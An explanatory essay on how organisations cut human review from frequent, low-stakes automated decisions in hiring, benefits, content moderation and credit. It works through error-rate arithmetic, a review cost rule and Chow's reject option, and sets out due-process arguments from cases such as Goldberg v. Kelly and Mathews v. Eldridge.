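# Where human review is removed first in high-volume, low-value automated decisions

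## What high-volume, low-value decisions are and how people review them

A high-volume, low-value decision is one that an organisation makes very often and that is worth little to it each time, though it may matter a good deal to the person affected. Examples include rejecting job applications, stopping benefit payments, taking down online posts and refusing small loans. Software now makes many of these decisions, or prepares them so fully that a person only has to click to confirm them. People disagree about what, if anything, should replace the staff who used to review each case.

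A graduate might apply for a trainee post at night and find a rejection in her inbox the next morning. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the usual process in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). She uploads a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches her application for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives it a score. If the score is below the employer's cut-off, the system rejects her, and the letter goes out before any recruiter has opened her file.

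Someone could have stepped in at almost every stage. Months earlier, staff at the employer chose what the score would reward and where the cut-off would be, and they could have tested both on last year's applicants. According to ICO's *Key findings*, some employers also start with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds the required qualification. A wrong tick there ends the application, and a recruiter could have checked the CV to see whether it was a mistake. Once the score existed, a recruiter could have read the application beside it, or read only the applications near the cut-off. After the rejection letter, the employer could have checked a few dozen random rejections to see how many applicants should have gone through. The graduate could also have asked for a person to look again.

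The employer here is the decider, the organisation that makes the decision or runs the system that makes it. The graduate is the affected person, and her rejection is an adverse decision, one that refuses, removes or reduces something for the person it concerns. The software may run on fixed rules or use machine learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds of system in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

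### How many decisions, and worth how much to whom

Workday, which sells recruitment software, told a US court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That count does not separate rejections decided by a person from automatic rejections based on a score.

In March 2026, US states had to decide whether 6.2 million people would keep their cover under Medicaid, which is for people on low incomes, or CHIP, which is for children. That figure is from the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) by CMS, the federal agency responsible for both programmes. States renewed 48% of these people "ex parte", which KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker* describes as an automated renewal that requires nothing from the person. So roughly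 three million of that month's decisions were automatic approvals. States dropped another 20%, about 1.2 million people, mostly for procedural reasons rather than because a state had found them ineligible.

Content moderation involves the most decisions. Platforms operating in the EU file a "statement of reasons" each time they restrict something a user has put up, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of them for the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. Few of the 3.8 billion are what most people think of as moderation. *EU · DSA Transparency Database*, a re-count of the same records, shows that a handful of marketplaces account for most of the total, and that Google Shopping alone delisted hundreds of millions of products in a month.

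Credit belongs with the other three because its decisions follow the same pattern, in which an applicant fills in a form, receives a score and is refused if the score misses a cut-off. The EDPS lists credit approvals with recruitment and social benefits among the decisions that organisations increasingly leave to automated systems.

"Low-value" describes what one decision is worth to the decider. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse has about 254 applicants for each job it advertises, by Greenhouse's own numbers. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant from a pool that size loses almost nothing, because it still has 253 others, quite possibly including one who is nearly as good, but the applicant may lose a year's salary. Similarly, a lender that wrongly refuses a £200 loan loses a few pounds of interest, while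 the person it refused may miss a rent payment.

The gap can be wider still in benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, list what algorithmic errors have cost recipients: ruined credit, lost independence, worse health and, at the far end, preventable death. Very little of that shows up in an agency's budget. (Taken together, of course, the decisions may be worth a great deal to the decider. No large platform could run without moderation. It is the single case that is cheap.)

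### Five kinds of review

The earliest check is a review of the rules before launch, when people examine the criteria, the data and the cut-off and decide whether to use the system at all. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefit recipients to have a say at this stage. One review covers every later decision, so it costs very little per case, but it cannot catch anything specific to a single case. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of managers and psychologists who configure hiring scores. They finish their work long before a given applicant applies, so they have no influence on her particular result.

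Prior review means that a person examines the case before the decision takes effect. The EDPS considers this the most important time for oversight because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. In the ICO's example of proper prior review, a recruiter reviews each candidate's score and answers, with the CVs available, and makes the final decision. Reviewers can have a much smaller role. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe a range in benefits work, from an official who approves or rejects a finished recommendation to one who uses the output as a tool in reaching their own decision.

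Under exceptions-only review, the system decides the ordinary cases and passes the unusual ones to staff. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, describes this arrangement in *När välfärden blir digital* (2026). Automated processes mainly decide cases where the claimant meets all the conditions, and caseworkers take the claims that deviate or are more complex. Which cases reach staff therefore depends heavily on what the designers count as unusual. The EDPS warns that organisations tend to assume a system will hand over cases it cannot handle, but that a system without an explicit mechanism for this may keep deciding them. Its example of a sensible trigger is an income record that conflicts with what the claimant declared.

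It also matters which cases people review. The Swedish arrangement approves easy claims automatically and leaves the doubtful ones to people. In the overnight job rejection, the machine issues the refusals and people spend their time on the candidates who scored well.

In a sampling audit, an organization checks a random sample of its decisions to estimate how often its system is wrong. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs one on the content it removes. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label each sampled item afresh as breaking the rules or not. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. Meta uses the share that broke the rules to estimate how often its removals are correct, and gives the estimate as a range to allow for chance.

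If 90 of 1,000 randomly sampled removals are wrong, the estimated error rate is 9%, and the true rate is very probably between about 7% and 11%, whether the platform removed a million items or a billion. But the audit doesn't identify wrong removals outside the sample, so it doesn't correct them by itself. A sample drawn only from removals also provides no information about harmful posts that stayed up.

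Review on appeal comes last, after the decision has taken effect. Somebody looks at the case again only if the affected person finds out about the decision and takes the trouble to object. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the decider reverses.

### Real and nominal review

A decider can have a person in the process and still have no review worth the name. The ICO's test is whether that person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Where the person formally approves the decision but lacks the time, information or authority to alter it, the review is nominal. (European data protection law calls a decision with no meaningful human involvement "solely automated" and uses that as a legal threshold, meaning a test for which decisions need human review or other safeguards.)

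An ICO case study shows how review can become nominal in ordinary work. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. She had the information and presumably the authority to give the reds a real review, as she did the greens, but used neither. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, even though she clicked the button.

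This is largely because review takes time. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career roles. Reading the 9,900 unsuccessful applications at one minute each would take 165 hours, more than four working weeks.

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the regulator concluded from what it saw that the tools were in practice making them. Vendors make a similar claim. Workday's matching tool gives employers a label for each applicant, such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Workday holds that its system cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). That may well be accurate, but the employer could be reading each application or just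 rejecting everyone marked "low" with a click.

Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than on paper. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, and that they may feel unqualified to question its output. Review can therefore be nominal even when the reviewer has plenty of time and a full file.

### Two meanings of "error rate"

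Suppose an agency uses a system to check 100,000 benefit payments for overpayments. The system flags and stops 2,000 of them, but 1,000 of those turn out to be proper. If the system was right about the 98,000 it left alone, it was wrong in 1% of all cases and in 50% of the cases it flagged.

Both figures are correct. An error rate is the share of wrong decisions within a particular group, so it is almost useless unless the group is named. The error rate among all cases equals the share flagged times the error rate among flagged cases (here 2% × 50% = 1%), plus the share of all cases that the system wrongly left alone. A decider can therefore lower the rate among all cases just by flagging fewer people, without getting better at telling proper payments from improper ones.

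Suppose 100 of the people who lost a payment file an appeal and 80 of them win, so the overturn rate is 80%. That rate describes only the appealed cases, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so it is a poor guide to either of the other two numbers.

Meta publishes both the share of all content it removes wrongly and the share of its removals that are correct, which it calls "precision". People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, of which Meta removed less than 1%, and less than 0.1% wrongly, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so eight or nine in every hundred removals were mistakes. The figures come from different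 quarters but are consistent, since 9% of a little under 1% is a little under 0.1%. The share of all content removed wrongly is more useful to someone about to post, and the share of removals that were mistakes to someone whose post has just been removed.

Neither rate gives the number of mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) measures that separately, as an estimated count of the rule-abiding items that Meta took down. At this scale the count can be very large even when the rate is tiny. For example, 0.1% of 200 billion items is 200 million. The count can also jump suddenly. In the last quarter of 2025 a bug more than doubled it for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period, though Meta's mistake rate otherwise held steady that quarter.

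Total harm is the combined loss to everyone affected, calculated as the number of decisions times the error rate times the average loss per error. If each wrongly stopped payment in the example costs its recipient £300 on average, the total is 100,000 × 1% × £300, or £300,000. The error rate has to be for the same group as the count, so using the 50% rate with the 100,000 decisions would make the total fifty times too big. The £300 covers only the recipient's loss, not what the agency gained or lost, and some losses, such as a missed prescription, are hard to express in pounds.

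The same total can also be spread differently across households. The 1,000 wrong stops might affect 1,000 households once each or, if one faulty record feeds every check, they might affect 100 households ten times each. Errors that repeatedly affect the same people because many decisions rely on one system or data source are called correlated errors. The formula accounts for them only if whoever sets the average loss allows for the tenth missed payment doing more harm than the first.

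## Why the cheapest decisions lose human review first

A decider pays for prior review on every case, but the review saves money only when the reviewer catches a mistake. If mistakes are rare and each one costs the decider very little, the review saves very little, while the wage bill stays the same.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, q the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, L the loss from one error and c the cost of one review. Without a reviewer, the expected loss on each case is p × L. With one, the decider pays c, and a share 1 − q of the errors still gets through, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Review is the cheaper option when

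p × q × L > c

or in words, when the loss it can be expected to prevent is bigger than its price. (This assumes that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. If they sometimes do, the expected loss from that counts as part of c.)

Suppose a review costs £5 and corrects 60% of errors, and a wrong refusal costs the decider £5 and the person refused £100. If the decider counts only its own loss, a review is worth p × 0.6 × £5, or £3 × p, where p is the error rate. Even if every decision were wrong, the review would save the decider £3 and cost £5, so the decider would not gain from it at any error rate. At a more realistic error rate of 5%, a review would have to cost less than 15 pence for the decider to gain.

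If we count both losses, L is £105 and a review is worth £63 × p. That passes £5 once p is above 7.9%, so review pays when more than about 8% of decisions are wrong. This is what happens, per case, when the decider drops review at three different error rates:

| Share of all decisions that are wrong | Decider gains | Affected people lose | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £4.91 | £1.80 | £3.11 better |
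| 8% | £4.76 | £4.80 | about even |
| 20% | £4.40 | £12.00 | £7.60 worse |

At 3%, dropping review is the right call overall, though the people wrongly refused still bear a loss and share in the saving only if the decider passes it on. At 20%, the decider mostly shifts costs to other people. The decider's own gain is almost the same in both rows, so a manager who looks only at the decider's accounts would hardly notice a move from 3% to 20%.

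The 8% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a wrong refusal costs the person £100. If it costs £20, review is worth paying for only when more than 33% of decisions are wrong, and if it costs £1,000, an error rate of under 1% is enough. About 9% of Meta's removals are mistakes, which could be above or below the threshold, since a lost holiday photo is probably worth much less than £100 to its owner and a lost advert may be worth much more to a small shop. TikTok reports a lower error rate. The company says that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct, according to Social Media Today, which leaves 2.4% wrong.

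Law can change how much a wrong decision costs the decider. If the decider had to pay £100 in compensation for each wrong refusal, its own L would be £105 and it would want review whenever review was worth having overall. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) find in *Humans in the Loop* that law already affects whether people stay in automated processes, and that liability rules can encourage or discourage keeping them there.

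The rule also leaves out the cost of building the system, which makes volume matter as well as value. If a system costs £1 million to build and is wrong 5% of the time, the decider in the example saves £4.85 a case by using it without review. Recovering the building cost would take about 206,000 cases, or about a century for an agency with 2,000 cases a year.

### Chow's reject option

The cost rule is a variant of one from pattern recognition, the study of how machines sort things into classes. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to classify an item. Researchers call this the reject option, where "reject" means handing the item over, not refusing an applicant. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of handing over at c. The machine should then decide for itself only if its most likely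 answer has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the probability must be above 80%, and the machine decides for itself at 88% just as it does at 96%.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses the threshold as a ratio of costs. If a correct decision costs nothing, the ratio reduces to c / L, which is £5 / £105, or 4.8%, in the example. The reviewer corrects only 60% of errors, and dividing 4.8% by 60% gives the earlier 7.9%.

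For a lender that would lose 50 pence on a wrongly refused loan and pay £5 to have somebody read the file, a review costs more than the error it might prevent. Work on the reject option often assumes that handing a case over never costs more than getting it wrong, as *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) does. That assumption is natural for a machine that reads medical scans, but it doesn't hold for this lender. Where there are only two possible answers and both kinds of error cost the same, Chow's formula sends no cases to review once a review costs more than half as much as an error, because a machine that picks the likelier answer is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

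Chow also assumed that the machine's probabilities are right. In real problems the true probabilities are usually unknown, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Deciders usually don't know p either, and dropping review can make it harder to estimate, because reviewers' corrections are one of the main ways to find out how often the system is wrong. A decider that drops review because p is low needs some other way, such as a sampling audit, to notice if p later rises.

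### Other reasons the reviewers go

Sometimes there are too many cases for staff to review. According to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, Australia's welfare agency had the staff to investigate about 20,000 income discrepancies a year by hand. It then started the automated scheme that the media called Robodebt, which sent about 20,000 letters a week.

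Platforms are close to the same limit. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026 and had 3,738 moderators covering the region (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If those moderators had checked every removal, each would have handled about 220 a working day. At two minutes per removal, that takes nearly seven and a half hours, with no time left for appeals or for checking uploads that stayed up.

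The organisation making a decision also spends less on review if somebody else does the work. Before Robodebt, an Australian compliance officer asked the person for payslips, generally wrote to the employer if the payslips didn't settle the matter, and typed the fortnightly pay into a debt calculator. The automated scheme left the collecting and typing almost entirely to the person. If the person sent nothing in time, the system worked out a debt from averaged annual tax data. Meers and colleagues regard this as fundamental to the scheme's efficiency and scale, because officers no longer had to step in. People now spent hours looking for payslips up to six years old, which nobody had warned them to keep, and the agency no longer had to count that time.

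Reviewers who rarely disagree with the system also start to look redundant. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, she changes 1.2% of decisions, and each correction costs the decider about £417 in reviews. That isn't worth it when the total loss from an error is £105. But if the system is wrong 12% of the time and the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, she also changes 1.2% of decisions. In that case, it might make sense to give her more time. If she caught 60% of the errors, each correction would cost about £69, well below the £105 it saves. A manager can't tell which situation they are in from the disagreement rate alone.

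Automation also brings in small cases that no one had examined before, so there was no human review to remove. An agency won't chase a suspected £30 overpayment if investigating it costs £50, but it will if it can send a letter for 50 pence, even if half the letters are wrong.

Something similar happens in moderation, often with good results. Meta (2026) announced in March that one of its newer AI systems was finding and dealing with 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. This helps the people the scammers were targeting, but any honest user wrongly included in the 5,000 faces a decision that nobody would previously have made about them.

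### How review disappears in stages

Human review usually disappears in stages. Full review of every case gives way to nominal review, then to review of exceptions only, and finally to review only on appeal.

The cost to the decider falls each time, but the protection doesn't fall in proportion. Nominal review is probably the worst value of the four. A click may cost only 10 pence, but it prevents almost nothing if q is close to zero. Exceptions-only review is the nearest to Chow's rule, because the decider pays for reviews only where p is high. Under appeal-only review, the people affected choose which cases are reviewed and do part of the work themselves.

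Facebook has gone through several of these stages. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) says that in the company's early years, users reported posts and staff reviewed them one by one. By 2020 the company had been using automation first for spam for years, and it was extending this to every type of violation where its software was nearly certain. Uncertain cases still went to staff, who would also spend more time on appeals and on measuring how well the automation worked.

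WYSU (2025) reported that Meta began using large language models in 2025 to clear posts it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that reviewers could focus on posts more likely to break them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which each system replaces existing methods once it has consistently outperformed them in tests. People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

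Some organizations skip stages when they remove human review. Robodebt went from having an officer in every investigation to having none for people who didn't respond.

### Cuts to moderation staff

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators in the EU in October 2024. That number fell to 5,807 by December, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, 41% below the October 2024 figure. Between the December count and the latest one, TikTok's monthly EU users rose from 159 million to 189 million, so users per moderator rose from about 27,000 to about 51,000. Software made 94.1% of EU removals in the first half of 2026 without human review.

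The latest count is 64 higher than the one before, so the decline had paused, but the pause may not last. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025) records that TikTok put around 300 jobs in Dublin at risk in 2025, reportedly in the unit that moderates content. On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced another 300 or so job cuts there, mostly in trust and safety, and the latest count predates those departures. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) lists automation among the company's reasons.

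Companies have moved, or planned to move, some review work to other sites instead of eliminating it. When TikTok put hundreds of British jobs at risk in August 2025, it planned to send part of the work to other European sites, according to The Irish Times' *Hundreds of jobs at risk in TikTok's UK operations* (2025). Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, attributes hundreds of job losses in Ireland and Spain to the same mix of AI and relocation. Moving review to a cheaper site lowers c, the cost of each review, so some cases that would have lost their human reviewer may keep one.

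Meta has concentrated its cuts on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company said in March 2026 it would rely less on vendors such as Accenture. Language models have since taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta plans for them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times.

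The Financial Times reported that Meta expects the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason for it, and says that in tests its models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Under the cost rule, a lower p makes review less worthwhile whatever the motive. The motive would matter if p rose again, because a company that cared mainly about accuracy would then bring reviewers back.

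*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises what staff told the Guardian, who described a much worse situation. They spoke of "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that the AI often removed posts it shouldn't have, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, because the 13% is an average, and a system can improve on average while its error rate in some smaller language stays well above the level that would justify the cost of human review.

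### Do the cheapest really go first?

The best evidence that companies assign human review by expected loss (p × L) comes from Meta. It ranks content for review by how much harm it could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, and in some cases software alone decides what to do about a user's report. The company explains that reviewers used to spend too much time on low-severity reports. This ranking is close to p × L, except that L is mostly the harm to people who see the post. A trivial-looking post with forty viewers therefore ranks at the bottom, however much it matters to the person who wrote it.

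In January 2025 Meta went further. It would keep searching for illegal and highly harmful content but rely more on users to report less severe violations (Meta, *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). Meta says its enforcement mistakes in the US fell by half, while the amount of violating content stayed largely the same in most areas. People who post probably gained from this particular change, because the software removed less content and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

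Meta similarly told NPR that it would automate only "low risks" in its internal product risk reviews, but The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports a plan to automate 90% of those reviews. If both are right, Meta considers nine in ten of its reviews low risk.

Hiring seems to follow the same order. In the ICO's examples, software rejects applicants at the early sift, where a mistake does the employer almost no harm. Choosing the wrong person at the final interview may affect the employer for years, so it has good reason to keep people involved in that decision.

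If the rule holds for credit, lenders will remove reviewers from small unsecured loans long before mortgages. Suppose 2% of refusals are wrong, an underwriter corrects 60% of them, and the lender would earn £20,000 from a mortgage and £5 from a small loan. Reviewing a refusal is then worth, on average, £240 to the lender for a mortgage and 6 pence for a small loan. This prediction is an inference from the arithmetic. Lenders' underwriting policies would be direct evidence if they stated the loan size below which nobody reads the file.

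Meta's newest AI systems are clear counter-examples, because they did not start with the lowest-value decisions. Their early tests covered scams and adult sexual solicitation, and Meta wants them to take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. This content is among the most harmful on the platform, but people find it hard or unpleasant to review, or can't keep up with it, so c is high and q is low. Meta reserves for people decisions such as appeals over disabled accounts, where mistakes do the user a lot of harm.

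Benefit claims are another exception. Försäkringskassan decides whether to send a claim to a caseworker based on how clear the claim is, so a large payment can go through without human review if the file is in order.

Both exceptions fit the full rule better than the claim that low-value decisions lose review first. Review should disappear earliest where p × q × L is smallest relative to c, and a low L is only one possible reason for that. Facebook automated spam review long before most other kinds, but spam was both low in value and easy to identify, so we can't tell from its history which mattered more. TikTok's latest reorganisation is also ambiguous. Net Influencer reports that the company is moving staff from "legacy frontline tasks" to specialised work that needs judgement, which could mean that the least important cases are losing their reviewers, or only that the easiest ones are.

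Public data does little to separate these explanations. The EU's moderation database leaves out the posts for privacy reasons, so the category label is the main clue to what a decision was about. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites substantial research finding that the database makes moderation data available without making moderation transparent. Platforms also report very unevenly. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives about two recorded decisions per monthly user for Pinterest and about one for every nine users for YouTube, a gap that may have as much to do with how they count as with how they moderate. Properly testing the order in which human review is removed would require monthly data on which kinds of case still reached a person, which staff totals and company announcements don't include.

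## The case for a person reviewing every decision that seriously affects someone

Under the cost rule, the decider stops having a person review small refusals because it has little to lose from a mistake. Some lawyers and advocates think the rule should instead count the losses of the person refused. In their view, anyone who faces a serious adverse decision should have a person look at the case, however little it is worth to the decider.

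Supporters of human review disagree about when the person should step in. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), studied US agencies that had handed benefits decisions to software, and called for better notices, better hearings and quality control of the code. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. They model this right on due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Under both proposals, a person looks at a particular case mainly when somebody objects.

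The Biden White House went further in its non-binding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It said people should consider "adverse or high-risk decisions" in fields such as employment, education and health, and should do so before any high-risk decision took effect. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, writing for benefits advocates, also want people involved in individual decisions.

### Facts the system has no field for

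US food stamp law counts people as homeless if they are staying temporarily, for up to 90 days, in another person's home. Citron describes a Colorado recipient whom the state's system turned down, and suggests that the programmers may have left people staying with relatives out of the definition of homelessness. A caseworker who knew the rule and heard that the claimant was sleeping on her sister's sofa would see that she qualified. The system used yes-or-no questions, including whether the claimant was a "beggar", which neither federal nor state policy required it to ask.

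Colorado had caseworkers on these claims, but they were typing in the answers. The claimant needed someone to review the result, with the power to change it.

Some questions are hard to reduce to data fields. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the examples of whether someone "needs" a service and whether she "intends" to deceive the agency. A claimant who reported her wages late may have been hiding them or may have been in hospital, and the payroll record would be the same in both cases.

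People can also notice a mistake and do nothing about it. In one of the White House's examples, a hospital's software mixed up a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she couldn't get pain relief. Even after she found the explanation herself, the doctors were afraid to override the system. Cases like these show that a person can see what the software missed, but they don't show how often reviewers notice such mistakes or act on them.

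### Somebody who can give reasons

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York City had to let welfare recipients argue their case in person before it stopped their payments. The deciding official had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to state the reasons for the ruling and the evidence behind it.

According to Citron, the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct why a system had refused someone. Programmers also changed rules while turning them into code, in effect making new policy without public debate. These claimants lacked what the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* calls "answerability", which includes being able to reach a person with the authority to review an outcome and change it.

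Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) separates three concerns about automated decisions: that they contain errors and bias, that nobody can show the reasoning to be legitimate, and that they fail to respect people's dignity and autonomy. Better software deals with the errors, but someone who cares about legitimacy or dignity can still want a person to review each decision, even if the software makes half as many mistakes as caseworkers do.

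This argument supports review on request more strongly than prior review. A claimant needs someone who can explain why her claim was refused and reverse the decision, but that doesn't require anyone to read the thousands of undisputed files. Software can also keep a proper record and cite the rule it applied, as Colorado's software should have done.

### One wrong and a good average

The agency described earlier checks 100,000 payments and wrongly stops 1,000 of them. Its system is right 99% of the time, but that does not help someone who has lost £300 she was entitled to. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues more generally that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off.

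But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court's majority warned that the cost of protecting people who are probably not entitled to benefits "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". At £5 a review, reading all 100,000 cases would cost £500,000. If reviewers corrected 60% of the errors, they would save 600 people from losing £300 each, a total of £180,000.

That is a bad deal in total pounds. It looks better to someone who thinks that losing £5 is trivial for nearly everyone and that losing £300 may mean missing the rent. People who judge by total harm can agree with that and give the £300 loss extra weight. The real disagreement is with people who think savings to others can't cancel a wrong to one claimant, however carefully anyone does the sums.

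### Who has to find the mistake

A person who has lost her welfare payment has to spend her time finding food and somewhere to live, which makes it harder to fight the agency. The Supreme Court gave this as a reason for requiring a hearing before payments stop. It quoted a law review article's view that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have".

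Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe much the same problem 55 years later. The letters are often vague or contradictory, and getting an explanation can take several trips to an office, or hours on the phone with no guarantee of reaching anyone. Claimants often have no lawyer and can't afford an expert to explain the software. Citron reports that parents whom a federal system wrongly listed as owing child support sometimes received no notice at all.

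A right to human review that applies only after a complaint doesn't help people who can't complain. So if this argument works, it supports having a person review decisions before they take effect, or at least having someone check cases without waiting to be asked.

### What Mathews v. Eldridge weighs

*Mathews* is the test US courts use to decide how much procedure the government owes a person before taking something away from them. It doesn't bind private employers, platforms or lenders, so of the four fields it matters mostly for benefits.

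Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected medical reports and concluded that he had recovered. He disagreed in writing, and the payments stopped anyway. He argued that he should have had a hearing first, as welfare recipients did after *Goldberg*.

The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects
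- the risk that the existing procedure gets it wrong, and how much additional procedure would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the additional procedure.

The Court's test is close to the cost rule, p × q × L > c. Here p is the risk of error, q is roughly the value of the additional procedure, and c is the public cost, including benefits paid to ineligible people while they wait for a hearing. The main difference is that the Court used Eldridge's loss for L, while a decider looking at its own accounts would use its own.

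He still lost. Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the Court expected people who lost them to be less desperate than people who lost welfare. It also thought doctors' reports were more reliable than the evidence in welfare cases, which often depend on whether an official believes the claimant.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Its decisions were reversed in 58.6% of the cases that people pursued past the first round of reconsideration. Among all denials, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding those already corrected on reconsideration. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence during the process, so a reversal didn't always mean that the first decision had been careless. But the figures also leave out everyone who was wrongly cut off and gave up.

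A small sum can count for a lot under the first heading. In 1965, according to figures the Court cited, the median disabled worker's family had an income of $2,836 a year and $940 in liquid assets, about four months' income. By the time of the case, it took more than a year to get from the cut-off to a decision after a hearing. Back pay would not have undone what happened to the Eldridges in the meantime. According to Justice Brennan's dissent, they had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

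The same loss is harder on a poorer household. A £60 cut takes 2% of a monthly income of £3,000 but 7.5% of an income of £800, and the household on £800 is much less likely to have savings to cover it.

*Mathews* gives little support to removing the reviewer altogether, though it is sometimes a convenient case for people who want less procedure. Eldridge was asking for a hearing on top of considerable human review. A doctor and a trained assessor handled his case, he could answer their tentative findings, and a federal examiner reviewed the result. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court found New York's procedure inadequate even though a caseworker had to discuss her doubts with the recipient and a supervisor had to agree before the city stopped a payment.

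Citron thinks the test also miscounts costs and benefits when software makes the decision. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to work out why a system cut off one claimant's $1,500. A court that looks only at that claimant will refuse to order the work. But if the same fault has affected 400 people, fixing the code saves $600,000, and applying the fix to the other 399 costs almost nothing. Citron writes that an analysis of one case includes the whole cost of the better procedure but "only a tiny fraction of its benefits".

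This seems right, but it mostly supports having experts examine the code. It is a weaker argument for having a person read every file, because the cost of reading recurs with each new case.

### The objection from volume

The obvious objection is that nobody can afford to review millions of cases properly, so requiring it will produce either huge bills or nominal review. Justice Black raised the cost in his dissent in *Goldberg*, when more than nine million Americans were on welfare, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it had already concluded weren't entitled. The majority accepted that the government probably couldn't recover that money, but thought prompt hearings and better use of staff would reduce the cost.

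Review in name only is the harder problem. Crootof and colleagues write that more than forty US government policies now require some human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, and that regulators often put people in roles where they are likely to fail. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, who side with advocates of human review, concede that people often struggle to judge an algorithm's advice, even after training.

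One reply is to limit the number of decisions to what reviewers can handle. Ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week reading cases, at 20 minutes a case, can review 900 a week, so the system would be allowed at most 900 adverse decisions a week. The White House came close to this when it called for enough review staff to keep up in good time, but it set no limit on decisions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to provide the people, time and money that oversight needs, and to avoid using an algorithm where it isn't appropriate. An agency that followed both recommendations but couldn't hire more reviewers would have to decide fewer cases.

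A cap would have drastically limited Robodebt, because the agency would have used up a year's worth of manual investigations in the first week of automated letters. Some real overpayments would have gone uncollected, but that may well have been acceptable, since the agency could have started with the largest and clearest debts.

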